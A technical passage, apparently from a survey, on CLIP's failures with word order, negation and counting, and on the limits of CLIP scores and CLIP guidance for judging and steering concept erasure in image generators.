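*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger and simpler test with more than 50,000 cases. Each case pairs an image with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with two parts swapped, and tests whether the model picks the correct one. An attribute case might swap the adjectives in a caption about a crouched cat and an open door. Guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 61% on verbs such as "eating" and 56% on spatial relations such as "behind". BLIP, another model of the time, reached 88% on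 attributes but only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs, so a model that does well on attributes may still do poorly on relations.

Their explanation is that CLIP can do well in training without using word order. They shuffled the words in a large set of captions, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse the", and had the models match captions with images again. Most did only slightly worse, even when they instead cut the images into nine squares and rearranged them. Knowing which things appear in the picture is usually enough for this task, as it is in CLIP's training.

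Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with harder comparisons, adding similar images and captions with rearranged words to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on attributes and relations. This supports their explanation, although the added captions resemble the ones in the test.

Later work suggests that the encoders may not be at fault. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds the problem in comparisons between images and texts, not within either one. If so, the image and text vectors may each record which object is red, while the cosine between them fails to reflect the match. A better way of comparing the vectors could then help without retraining the encoders.

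CLIP also counts poorly, a weakness Radford and colleagues listed when they introduced the model. The cause is probably again that training rarely requires the skill. A batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in a number, so CLIP can usually find the right one without counting. During steering, removing one of two unwanted dogs may therefore barely change the score for "two dogs".

### Negation

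CLIP's errors with negation are a direct problem for steering away from a concept. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, a model has to choose the correct description of an image from four. For a kitchen scene, the correct answer says there is a person but no fork, and one of the wrong answers says there is a fork but no person. The wrong answers are plausible because the missing objects often appear with the objects in the picture.

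CLIP chose correctly for 39.2% of the questions based on COCO photographs, where guessing gives 25%. On VOC2007, another photo collection, it was right 82% of the time when the correct answer described what was in the image and 3% of the time when it described what was missing.

A model that ignores "no" would produce a result this far below chance. Suppose the picture shows a motorbike and no person. The model would score the false statement "there is no motorbike" higher than the true statement "there is no person", because only the motorbike is in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most CLIP models often made this mistake.

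Negation affects image search less. Adding negations to COCO captions reduced the share of searches in which CLIP put the right image among its top five from 54.8% to 48.0%. The rest of the caption still describes the image, so CLIP can usually find it without understanding the negation. The falls were larger on a set of image pairs that differed in only one object, made with Stable Diffusion and negative prompts. NegCLIP lost 23 percentage points on this set, and ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negations, lost 18.

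They also compared the text vectors directly. For each object, they wrote 24 sentences that affirmed it and 24 that negated it, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions. With CLIP, the two groups overlapped. ConCLIP separated them but put the negated sentences for all objects at nearly the same point, so the vectors for "no dog" and "no car" were almost the same. A language model for sentences separated the vectors both by object and by whether the sentence was negated.

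A two-dimensional plot shows only the largest differences, so CLIP's vectors may still weakly encode "no". *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of the text encoder that process negation, which suggests the word has some effect. In most NegBench questions, the effect is evidently too small to outweigh the match between the object's name and the picture.

In the main results of Alhamoud and colleagues, CLIP models with up to 632 million parameters did no better on the multiple-choice questions than smaller ones, and neither did the newer SigLIP and AIMV2. The finding about size is less certain because their appendix gives the largest CLIP 32.1% on COCO and 38.3% on VOC2007, compared with 24.3% and 27.0% for the smallest in the same family. The appendix also gives the original CLIP 16.3% on COCO instead of 39.2%, without explaining the difference. The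 exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but all of them are too low for a model used to judge whether something is missing.

Researchers disagree about why CLIP handles negation poorly. *Not Just What's There* (2026) blames the training data, citing a count in which at most 0.7% of captions contained negation. Alhamoud and colleagues also blame the data. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem comes from both scarce data and the way models compare images with texts.

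The fine-tuning results support both explanations. Further training on about 10 million ordinary image-caption pairs lowered CLIP's COCO accuracy from 39.2% to 34.7%, while training on the same images with negated captions raised it to 47.3%, so the data matters. Adding a loss that makes CLIP choose between four similar captions for the same image raised it to 54.4%, so the training task matters too. But the model still got almost half of the questions wrong after training on tens of millions of synthetic captions. The extra loss also lowered the share of successful ordinary image searches from 58.5% to 54.2%.

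The model LLaVA did much better than CLIP on the same questions, although it uses a CLIP image encoder. LLaVA passes the encoder's output to a language model, which was trained on many more negated sentences than CLIP. This suggests that the image encoder captures enough to tell that a fork is missing, and that CLIP loses this information when it processes the text or takes the cosine. The comparison isn't exact, because LLaVA was given all four captions together, while CLIP scored each one separately.

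*Not Just What's There* tries to improve how CLIP handles negation by adding a separate module and leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. It argues that fine-tuning the text encoder may damage what CLIP already does well. Ordinary search results do get worse after fine-tuning, which suggests that this risk is real.

For steering, lowering the score for an unwanted object is therefore safer than raising the score for its absence. Suppose, ignoring the gap, that a picture of a dog and the text "a dog" both have the vector (1, 0), an empty lawn has (0.2, 0.98) and the text "no dog" has (0.95, 0.31). The similarity to "no dog" is 0.95 for the dog and 0.49 for the lawn, so raising it would move the picture towards a dog. The similarity to "a dog" is 1 for the dog and 0.2 for the lawn, so lowering it would move the picture towards the lawn.

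### Written words

CLIP can also mistake a written word for the thing it names. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Web images often contain text that also appears in their captions, such as the name on a product or a poster, so CLIP probably learned to use that text to find the right caption.

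Text in an image can mislead a CLIP-based test of erasure. A poster with the word "Snoopy" but no dog may score highly for Snoopy, so the test would count a successful removal as a failure. Text that names something else could lower the score while Snoopy is still visible, so a failed removal could pass. Checking such images with an object detector, or a person who knows to ignore the text, would help.

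### CLIP as a judge of erasure

Gaintseva and colleagues provide a useful check on CLIP because they scored erased images with it and also showed a random sample to people. Participants selected every image from which Snoopy was gone. In a separate test, they saw images of Mickey made by models from which Snoopy had been erased and ranked them by how much of Mickey remained:

| | SPM | CASteer | Receler |
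|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for Snoopy | 60.9 | 45.8–48.5 | 45.7–49.1 |
| Images in which people found Snoopy | 44.4% | 3.3% | 0% |
| CLIP score for Mickey | 74.4 | 70.4 | 55.6–63.4 |
| Average rank for Mickey (1 = most) | 1.05 | 2.22 | 2.73 |

The ranges cover CASteer with and without clipping and two settings of Receler. CLIP scores and the participants' judgments both indicate that SPM removes Snoopy much less thoroughly than the other two methods, and both rank the methods in the same order for Mickey. So CLIP can detect a large difference between methods on a concept it recognizes well.

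The CLIP score can't reliably separate CASteer from Receler on Snoopy, but the human study may not be able to either. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements used to calculate the percentages. If people saw the same number of images from each method, 3.3% and 44.4% would fit 3 and 40 images out of 90, and a difference of 3 images could easily be chance.

SPM's images for "Snoopy" scored 60.9, and people still found him in almost half of them. Ordinary, successful pictures of legislators average almost the same score, 61.0. Without a reference score for each concept, we can't tell much from a CLIP score about how much of the concept remains.

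The average also doesn't show whether every image contains a little of Snoopy or some images contain all of him. A rough calculation favours the second. Unsteered images score 78.5, and Receler's images, in which people found no Snoopy, score about 47.4 on average over its two settings. A mixture of 44.4% unsteered images and 55.6% Receler images would score 0.444 × 78.5 + 0.556 × 47.4 = 61.2, close to SPM's 60.9. This doesn't prove that SPM either keeps or removes Snoopy completely, but it would explain why the score and the human count agree.

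The same reference points also help normalise the scores. For their plots, Gaintseva and colleagues divide each score by the unsteered score, which gives 78% for SPM and 62% for CASteer with clipping. These values make it look as if most of Snoopy remains in both. If we instead set Receler's score to 0% and the unsteered score to 100%, SPM falls between 40% and 46%, depending on Receler's setting. That range includes the 44.4% that people found. This comparison covers one character and one set of methods, so the agreement may not hold elsewhere.

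Wu and colleagues used CASteer to erase Snoopy, then classified the resulting images with CLIP. It still labeled 35.0% of them as Snoopy, about ten times the share in which people found him. The human figure comes from another group's run of CASteer, so the images may differ. The classifier may also add to the gap because it picks the closest label on its list, which may be "Snoopy" even for a white cartoon dog that nobody would call Snoopy.

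CLIP's weaknesses are more serious when it is used to check that steering hasn't harmed images of other concepts. After CASteer erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Mickey's score fell by only about 4 points, although the FID of his images was about 90. On SANA, the score fell only from 76.1 to 74.9, with an FID of 94.3. The score for dogs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 65.2 to 66.0, although steering had changed those images too.

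Steering by subtracting a fixed amount at α = 2 gave Mickey a CLIP score of 70.7 and an FID of 141.1, while CASteer's projection rule gave 70.4 and 93.0. By CLIP score alone, the two methods look equally good because Mickey stays recognisable under both, but the higher FID indicates that subtracting a fixed amount changed the pictures much more.

A new background or pose raises FID too, so a high FID doesn't mean that the pictures got worse. But SPM changed the images of Mickey much less than CASteer did, and people almost always ranked SPM's images first, which suggests that at least some of the change FID measured affected Mickey himself.

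FID can also miss damage that CLIP detects. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered away from nudity by a fixed amount (α = 1), the FID on ordinary COCO captions rose only from 14.04 to 14.07, but the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.6. This suggests that the pictures still looked normal but matched their captions less well. These COCO scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, without the factor of 2.5 used in the Snoopy scores, so 31.3 corresponds to about 78 on the Snoopy scale.

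CLIP has a further disadvantage when it scores images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, because that model also uses a CLIP text encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that generators with this encoder have trouble drawing the relations in a prompt, and suspect that the encoder's poor handling of word order is the cause. If the prompt says that a dog is behind a tree, the generator may draw the dog in front, and the CLIP score may not reflect the error. A scoring model with a different text encoder is less likely to make the same mistakes as the generator.

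People can judge things that CLIP doesn't measure, but the result depends on what they are asked. Gaintseva and colleagues also compared CASteer and SPM on prompts that named Mickey. In 185 judgements of which image had less of him, people chose CASteer 108 times and SPM 9 times, and said 68 times that both had removed him completely. For prompts that only implied Mickey, they said 25 times that both had removed him completely. The drop suggests that SPM removed him completely less often when the prompt didn't name him. A count of the images that still showed Mickey would have made the size of the change clearer.

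### Scores based on questions

Asking a model about the picture avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced VQAScore, which gives a model the image and a question such as "Does this figure show a dog behind a tree?" and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. The paper reported that VQAScore matched human judgements better than CLIPScore did, especially for prompts with several objects, attributes or relations.

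The model differs from CLIP mainly in that it processes the question and image together, whereas CLIP first reduces each input to one vector. Its language model has also learned from text in which word order and negation matter. LLaVA's better results on NegBench are consistent with this explanation. A probability is easier to interpret than a cosine, though a value of 0.7 may mean different things for different questions.

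For erasure, the questions can be simpler. Guo and Du tested their negative-prompt method on 200 pairs of prompts in which the unwanted thing was often part of the wanted one, such as a bike without wheels. A language model wrote the prompts and two questions for each pair: whether the main object was there, with or without the unwanted part, and whether the unwanted part was missing. A different model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered both questions for each image.

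Both questions are needed because a method could remove the wheels by removing the whole bike, which would count as a success if we asked only the second question. A single CLIP score for "a bike without wheels" would be even less useful, since it would probably be highest for an ordinary bike with wheels.

These models make mistakes too. Alhamoud and colleagues cite the NaturalBench benchmark, on which strong models such as GPT-4o did much worse than people, often because of answer biases such as a tendency to say "yes". If a model is asked whether an erased concept is still in an image, this tendency would make the removal look less complete than it is. Models can also make removal look more complete than it is. In the test by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in the erased images less than half as often as people did.

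Unsteered images provide a partial check on such a judge. On SANA, GPT-4o recognised Kelly McKernan's style in only 70% of the unsteered images meant to have it, compared with 100% for Van Gogh. Either SANA reproduces her style less well or GPT-4o recognises it less well. In both cases, GPT-4o's failure to find the style after steering is weaker evidence of erasure for McKernan than for Van Gogh. Having people label a sample of steered and unsteered images would show which explanation is right, and how often GPT-4o misses a style that is present or reports one that is absent.

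## CLIP similarity as a guidance signal while an image is being generated

CLIP guidance is riskier than using CLIP to judge finished images. The sampler changes the image along the gradient of CLIP similarity, moving down the gradient to steer away from a concept. It therefore favours the changes that affect the score most, whether or not they change what the image shows.

### From a score to a changed denoising step

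At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image from the noisy image xₜ and the predicted noise ε̂ as before, x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ·ε̂) / aₜ, and CLIP scores the estimate against the text. If S(x̂₀) is the cosine, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the noisy image:

g = (1/aₜ)·(I − bₜ·J)ᵀ·∇S(x̂₀)

Here J contains the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to xₜ, so computing g means passing the gradient back through CLIP and then through the whole generator. The sampler lowers the similarity by continuing with a changed noise prediction:

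ε̃ = ε̂ + s·bₜ·g

A minus sign would raise the similarity instead. The factor s sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose aₜ = 0.6, bₜ = 0.8, and one entry of the image has xₜ = 0.5 and ε̂ = 0.1. The estimated clean value is 0.70. With g = 0.05 and s = 2, the noise prediction rises to 0.18, so the clean estimate falls to 0.59, against the gradient.

The formula comes from classifier guidance. If p(x) is the distribution the generator has learned, the goal is to sample from p(x)·exp(−s·S(x)), in which pictures that resemble the text are rarer. The gradient of this product's logarithm is ∇log p − s·∇S, which gives the formula for ε̃, since the noise prediction is −bₜ times the gradient of log p. In rectified-flow models the clean estimate is zₜ − t·v, so the sampler adds a multiple of the gradient to the velocity v.

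This derivation has a gap. The exact correction uses the average of exp(−s·S) over all the pictures a noisy image could still become, whereas CLIP guidance scores a single estimated picture. Suppose half of the possible pictures contain a dog and score 0.30 for "a dog", and the other half score 0.10. The exact correction would make the second half more likely. The estimate x̂₀ is a blur of both halves, and no one can predict how CLIP will score it. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that sampling from the exact target distribution is computationally intractable even for simple rewards, so every practical method approximates it.

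The blur is worst early in generation, before the layout of the picture is settled. In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) point out that the estimate gives little useful signal at that stage. They replace it with a flow map, a network trained to jump from any noise level to any other, including straight to the finished picture. CLIP or another reward then scores something that looks like a real image even at the start. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of network to guide an image with as few as three network evaluations.

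Some methods leave out J to save memory, but Huang and colleagues give a reason to keep the corresponding term. If realistic images form a smooth surface in the space of all pixel values, passing the gradient back through an exact flow map removes the part that points off the surface, toward meaningless pixel patterns. The one-step estimate only approximates that map, and real images don't form a perfectly smooth surface. Huang and colleagues still warn that strong guidance promotes reward hacking.

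### Noisy images, crops and the starting noise

Another way to avoid scoring a blur is to train CLIP on noisy images. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, a text-to-image model from OpenAI, did this with the usual contrastive loss, giving the image encoder the noisy picture and the step number. The sampler can then score xₜ directly:

μ̃ = μ + s·Σ·∇(f(xₜ)·g(c))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the next denoising step, f(xₜ) is the vector for the noisy image, and g(c) is the vector for the caption. With a perfectly trained contrastive model, this also closes the gap in the derivation. The model's score, multiplied by its learned factor, equals the log of how much more likely the noisy image makes the caption, up to a constant. The caption's probability given the noisy image already accounts for every picture that image could become.

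Most people who tried CLIP guidance used the public CLIP, which was not trained on noisy images. Nichol and colleagues note that getting recognisable pictures this way usually required data augmentation and extra losses. The common augmentation is to cut random crops from the estimated image, resize each to CLIP's input size and average the gradients. A pixel pattern that falsely raises CLIP similarity at one position and scale tends not to do so at others, so its effect mostly averages out, while a real dog is still recognisable in every crop that shows it. When steering away from "a dog", however, many crops contain only background, and their gradients still push that background to look less like a dog.

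Nichol and colleagues compared their noise-trained CLIP with a popular program of this kind by Katherine Crowson and judged their own images as good or better. The two set-ups also used different diffusion models, and only one had an upsampler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training CLIP on noise.

A third approach leaves the denoising steps alone and changes the random noise that generation starts from. ReNO, a method by Eyring and colleagues, does this for generators that draw a picture in one step. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), write its update as

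ε ← ε + η·∇(K(ε) + λ·R(G(ε, p), p))

where G(ε, p) is the picture for noise ε and prompt p, R is the reward, η is the step size and K keeps ε close to ordinary random noise. They ran 100 such updates per image. A negative λ lowers the reward. Huang and colleagues show that ReNO amounts to guidance applied only at the start of generation. CLIP then always scores a finished picture, and every result is something the generator can draw from some noise, which should make meaningless pixel patterns harder to reach.

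### Comparing changes instead of images

The CLIP similarity of one image to one text is a poor training signal. In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) tried to retrain a generator by maximising this similarity and found that training added pixel-level perturbations that fooled CLIP. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) describes the same problem. Maximising similarity also does nothing to preserve variety, since a generator could achieve it by always producing the single best-scoring image.

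Gal and colleagues therefore compared the change in the image with the change in the text. They kept a frozen copy of the generator, which was a GAN (an older type of model that draws an image in one pass), and trained a second copy. For the same random input, the two copies give an original and an edited picture:

ΔI = CLIP(edited image) − CLIP(original image)

ΔT = CLIP(target text) − CLIP(source text)

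L = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

To remove glasses with the directional CLIP loss, the source text could be "a face with glasses" and the target text "a face". The target doesn't need the word "without", which CLIP handles badly. The two texts are like the prompt pairs used to learn a concept direction, except that the subtraction takes place in CLIP's embedding space.

The directional loss also removes the offsets that make plain CLIP scores hard to compare. If we again write image vectors as m + a and text vectors as n + b, the averages m and n cancel in the differences ΔI and ΔT, and the dot product of these differences is (a₂ − a₁)·(b₂ − b₁).

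A small example shows why the loss favours variety. If we ignore that CLIP vectors have length 1, two original images could lie at (1, 0) and (3, 0), with ΔT = (0, 1). If the edited images lie at (1, 1) and (3, 1), both have moved exactly along ΔT and the loss is 0. If both become the same picture at (2, 2), the changes are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), each with a cosine of 0.89 with ΔT, so the loss is 0.11. The penalty for collapsing is fairly mild here, and would be milder if the shared picture lay further along ΔT.

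*HyperDomainNet* (2022) reports that generators trained with the directional loss still collapse. It argues that cosine similarity is a natural measure for CLIP vectors, which lie on a sphere, but not for the differences between them. To counter the collapse, it adds a loss that preserves the similarities between pairs of images during training.

The cosine also ignores length. An edit that moves the image slightly in the right direction has the same loss as one that removes the glasses completely, so something else, such as how long training runs, has to determine how far the edit goes.

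In Gal and colleagues' sample images, the plain similarity loss never gave meaningful results, while the directional loss worked across many styles and animals. They say the directional loss works best for style and fine detail and may work poorly for changes of shape. Removing a person or an object from a scene is therefore one of the harder cases.

*DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) applied the directional loss to diffusion models. It first runs the sampler backwards to turn a real photograph into a partly noisy image, stopping at a step between 300 and 600 out of 1,000. This process is deterministic, so running it forwards again almost restores the photograph. The method then fine-tunes the model so that the forward run produces an edited picture. Fine-tuning uses the directional loss plus an identity loss that penalises differences from the original in pixels and, for portraits,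 in facial identity. It takes one to seven minutes per edit. Mixing the noise predictions of the original and fine-tuned models then sets the strength of the edit.

Training is slow partly because each update passes gradients back through several denoising steps. *Towards Real-time Text-driven Image Manipulation with Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2023) avoids this by applying the loss to the one-step clean estimate. That estimate lacks fine detail, so the method restores the detail at the end by generating the edited picture over a few steps.

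Asyrp, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh introduced in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), leaves the weights unchanged and uses the directional loss to learn a shift in the bottleneck of the U-Net. Each deterministic denoising step computes

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁·x̂₀ + bₜ₋₁·ε̂

and Asyrp uses the shifted prediction only for x̂₀, keeping the original ε̂ in the second term. If both terms used it, the changes would nearly cancel. For example, let aₜ = 0.6 and bₜ = 0.8 at one step, and 0.62 and 0.785 at the next. A change of δ in the predicted noise alters the first term by −0.827·δ and the second by 0.785·δ, which leaves only −0.042·δ. Changing the first term alone has about twenty times the effect.

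Asyrp learns a concept direction in the sense used so far. CASteer computes its direction from the generator's responses to prompts, while Asyrp learns its direction from the difference between CLIP's embeddings of two texts. Asyrp can therefore edit images from generators that don't accept prompts, but its direction also picks up CLIP's associations. Gal and colleagues found that using CLIP to train a face generator towards "doctor" produced mostly men, and training it towards "nurse" produced mostly women.

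### Does a lower score mean the concept is gone?

CLIP gives pictures of dogs a high similarity score with the text "a dog", so if the sampler keeps lowering that score, the dog should disappear. This works only if the score tracks whether a dog is present, its gradient leads to a picture without one, and there is no easier way to lower the score than removing the dog.

CLIP similarity tracks whether a distinctive main subject is present. For Snoopy, ranking the erasure methods by CLIP score gave roughly the same order as people's rankings. But the score for "a dog" also depends on things unrelated to dogs. If the image embedding is m + a and the text embedding is n + b, where m and n are the averages over all images and all texts, then the gradient of their cosine with respect to a points along n + b. Only b is specific to dogs, so lowering the score also pushes the image away from texts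 in general, which could produce a picture that no caption describes well. Subtracting the similarity to a neutral text, such as "a photo", would remove n from the gradient.

The score also has no natural zero to mark the concept as absent. An empty lawn might score 0.15 for "a dog", and the sampler can still lower this to 0.10. CLIP guidance with a fixed strength therefore keeps changing pictures that never contained a dog, much like the fixed rule that subtracts a concept direction from every patch. A negative prompt has less of this problem because its effect shrinks as the two predictions become more alike. A developer could stop the guidance below a threshold, but would have to set that threshold separately for each concept.

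The gradient is also limited because it only shows how the score responds to very small changes, and removing a dog takes a large, coordinated one. CLIP may still recognise a dog with half its fur replaced by grass, so the score might not fall steadily as the image changes into an empty lawn. Early in generation, before there is a dog, a small push could still change the layout, but the clean estimate is at its blurriest. Most of the layout is fixed by the time CLIP can recognise the dog reliably.

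The weakest of the three assumptions is that no easier change lowers the score. CLIP commonly takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose these numbers run from −1 to 1 and each affects the cosine at a rate of only 0.0001 per unit. If the response is roughly linear, changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the cosine by 0.15. That could take a picture of a dog from 0.30 to 0.15 without any visible difference. The perturbations that Gal and colleagues saw when they raised similarity come from the same weakness, and the same mathematics applies to lowering it.

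A diffusion model offers some protection, since each later denoising step tends to make the image realistic again. But some realistic changes may also lower the score without removing the dog. The sampler could shrink the dog, hide it in shadow, put a sign with some other word next to it or fill the scene with other things.

### Why "unlike a dog" says so little

Raising an image's similarity to "a cat" narrows the choice of pictures much more than lowering its similarity to "a dog". In a space of 512 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, so nearly all fall within 0.13 of zero. Only a tiny region has a cosine near 1 with any given vector, and almost all of the space is unlike it. Real CLIP vectors are not spread evenly, but the same holds for pictures. Most possible pictures, including blank walls, city maps and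 random noise, contain no dog.

The CLIP vector least similar to that of "a dog" is its exact opposite, which need not correspond to a lawn or any other sensible picture. Strong guidance may therefore produce a strange image. With weak guidance, what replaces the dog depends on the prompt and the generator. The directional loss avoids much of this problem by specifying what should replace the dog.

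Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted starting noise that would make the prompt "photo of a doctor" produce, for instance, a Black female doctor. Their loss rewarded similarity to reference images and to texts such as "Black female doctor", and penalized similarity to each unwanted text, such as the opposite gender or "two people", with a term 1 + cos. The unwanted texts only helped to refine a target that the reference images had already defined.

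Even so, the search often failed. They had to start with a prompt that named the gender and switch to the neutral prompt after 200 updates. They aimed for equal numbers of four racial groups, but a classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 images as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino. Some of this imbalance may come from the classifier, which could easily confuse Latino and White faces. The result still suggests that the generator's biases can outweigh a CLIP loss with several positive targets, so repulsion alone would probably work less well.

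### GLIDE: higher CLIP scores, lower human ratings

The classic comparison of CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance is in GLIDE, where Nichol and colleagues increased the strength of each and plotted CLIP score against FID. CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance. But when they compared the two methods on pairs of automatic measures that didn't use CLIP, classifier-free guidance was equal or better almost everywhere.

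They then asked people to compare pairs of images for the same COCO caption, with 1,000 comparisons on realism and another 1,000 on how well the picture fitted the caption. For each method they used the strength that people had liked best in a separate test. The results are Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

| Guidance | Fit with the caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
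| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

Based on the Elo differences, classifier-free guidance would be expected to win about 71% of comparisons with CLIP guidance on realism and 62% on caption fit, counting ties as half a win. People therefore preferred it even on caption fit, which the CLIP score is supposed to measure.

Images made with CLIP guidance would still beat unguided images 69% of the time on fit with the caption, though only 52% of the time on realism. The CLIP gradient evidently carried some information about the text, but less than the CLIP score indicated.

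Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score. The human ratings fit this explanation but don't prove it. The guide was a large CLIP trained on noisy images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the score came from a smaller public CLIP, so whatever inflated the score had to work on both models. Meaningless pixel patterns can do this, but so can visible features, such as an extra copy of the object or a written word, that both models score too highly because they were trained on overlapping data with the same loss. Crops and robust encoders help mainly against pixel patterns. Whether the cause is pixel patterns or visible features, a second CLIP isn't a safe held-out evaluator for images guided by the first.

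The 2021 comparison tested steering towards a caption. It helps explain why classifier-free guidance became standard, but it doesn't measure how well either method removes a concept.

GLIDE also shows that a CLIP guide can bring back content that was filtered out of a generator's training data, which matters to anyone who removes a concept from a generator and releases its weights. Nichol and colleagues filtered people and some violent or hateful images out of the training data for a small version of the model. When they guided it with a public, unfiltered CLIP, it could still produce face-like objects and some hateful imagery. The images were about as good as those made with the same CLIP and an ordinary public diffusion model, so the filtered generator added little to what people could already make.

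### Distant targets

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (2026) tests how far a reward can move an image away from the class given to the generator. The generator receives one ImageNet class, such as "panda", while the reward favours images that match a prompt naming another, such as "lion". The experiments cover 50 such pairs, ranging from close to distant as measured by CLIP's text vectors. The reward is HPSv2, a CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between images.

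Steering worked for close pairs. A separate image classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81 after steering from panda to lion. Steering stopped working beyond a certain distance, but the reward hardly reflected this. The steered images still had an HPSv2 score of 0.34, close to what images of the right class receive, while two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward, another preference model, scored them −0.71, compared with 0.30 for images of the right class. They lay far from both classes in the feature space of DINOv2, an image encoder. The images apparently no longer showed pandas or anything else recognisable.

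The same thing happened with PickScore as the reward, so it isn't specific to HPSv2. The paper cautions that its judges share CLIP-style pretraining and may not reflect the truth. But shared pretraining should make the judges more likely to share the reward's errors, so their rejection of the images makes the result more convincing, even if the exact figures are uncertain. An average of 0.14 could also hide a few clear successes among many failures.

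Adding a classifier's output to the reward preserved the class better but lowered the reward, and the paper presents this as a trade-off, not a solution. All the experiments use one kind of generator, which takes only a class as input, so a text-to-image model might follow a distant reward further.

The result matters for steering away from a concept in two ways. First, the reward may be able to guide a small change, such as taking glasses off a face, but a good score is little evidence of success when the change is large, such as removing the main subject. Second, when the only instruction is to avoid the concept, an image that belongs to no class at all counts as a success. A "panda" classifier would detect no panda in such an image, so a test also needs to check that the image shows something sensible.

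### Changes to people's apparent gender and race

CLIP guidance can also alter parts of a picture that the prompt leaves open. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with noise that produced people of various apparent genders and races for neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They used ReNO to raise each of several rewards and checked whether the people still looked the same. As a control, they included a reward that depends only on fine texture and is not learned from data.

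The following figures are for apparent gender, averaged over three generators:

| Reward | Female to male | Male to female |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity, raised | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| Texture control, raised | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| CLIP similarity, lowered | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Texture control, lowered | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The paper's text gives the first figure as more than 26%, slightly above the 25.8% in its chart. Of the 873 images initially labelled female, about 225 changed to male, while about 124 of the 927 labelled male changed to female. The share of women fell from 48.5% to about 43%. With the texture control it fell to about 46%, so nearly half of the net shift may come from optimising the noise, whatever the objective. The starting noise had been found by a search, and disturbing it may let the generator return to its usual depiction of a doctor.

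The effect on race was larger. Across the three other groups, an average of 36.2% of images changed to White when the optimisation raised CLIP similarity, compared with about 20% for the control.

The labels also come from CLIP. A CLIP image encoder assigned each picture to the group whose average face in a photo database it most resembled. A change in lighting or pose might have altered some labels without changing the person, and an optimisation that targets CLIP could affect these labels more than the control does. Having people label the pictures would settle this. The rewards also weren't matched in strength, so a larger drift may partly reflect stronger optimisation.

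If the labels are broadly right, the pictures still show a doctor, but a different one, so the changes are not meaningless pixel patterns. CLIP similarity evidently rises when a person fits the stereotype for the job, and the optimisation uses this.

Lowering the CLIP score caused no more gender drift than the control. This is mildly reassuring, but the optimisation lowered the similarity to the whole prompt, and the paper doesn't report whether the doctor or the hospital disappeared. Steering away from a concept with a strong gender association could cause more drift. If CLIP links "nurse" with women, replacing a female nurse with a male one may be an easy way to lower the score for "nurse".

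Rewards built on CLIP can add content that developers want to remove. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised for PickScore, which was fine-tuned from a CLIP model, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. If a developer combines such a reward with steering away from nudity, the two may work against each other.

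### Adversarially trained CLIP encoders

The gradients may be bad only because ordinary CLIP is easy to fool, a weakness that adversarial training addresses directly. During training, an algorithm searches for the small pixel change that most damages the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to produce the right output despite it. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, fine-tuned CLIP this way and found that its gradients looked more like the objects in the text and less like noise. They could also produce recognisable pictures without a generator, by following the gradient on the pixels themselves.

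This addresses the problem of invisible perturbations well. If a change of 0.01 per pixel can no longer move the cosine by 0.15, the sampler has to make visible changes, which are more likely to involve the object. It also suggests that guidance could work with fewer crops.

But adversarial training protects CLIP only against changes up to a chosen size, and guidance can change an image far more than that over dozens of steps. It also doesn't remove the visible shortcuts. Making a nurse male, hiding a dog behind a sofa or adding a sign with a misleading word changes the picture a lot, so an encoder that ignores small perturbations will still respond. Adversarial training doesn't teach CLIP to handle "no" or to count unless it also includes captions that require these skills. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, so the score may become a slightly worse measure of the concept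 even as its gradient improves.

*CLIPAG* produces its pictures by raising similarity to text that describes what should appear. A robust gradient for "a dog" can identify the pixels that make up the dog, but it still doesn't specify what should replace them. A fair test for steering away would guide the same starting noise with an ordinary and a robust encoder, adjust the strengths until both change the image by the same amount, and count the remaining dogs with a detector that isn't based on CLIP.

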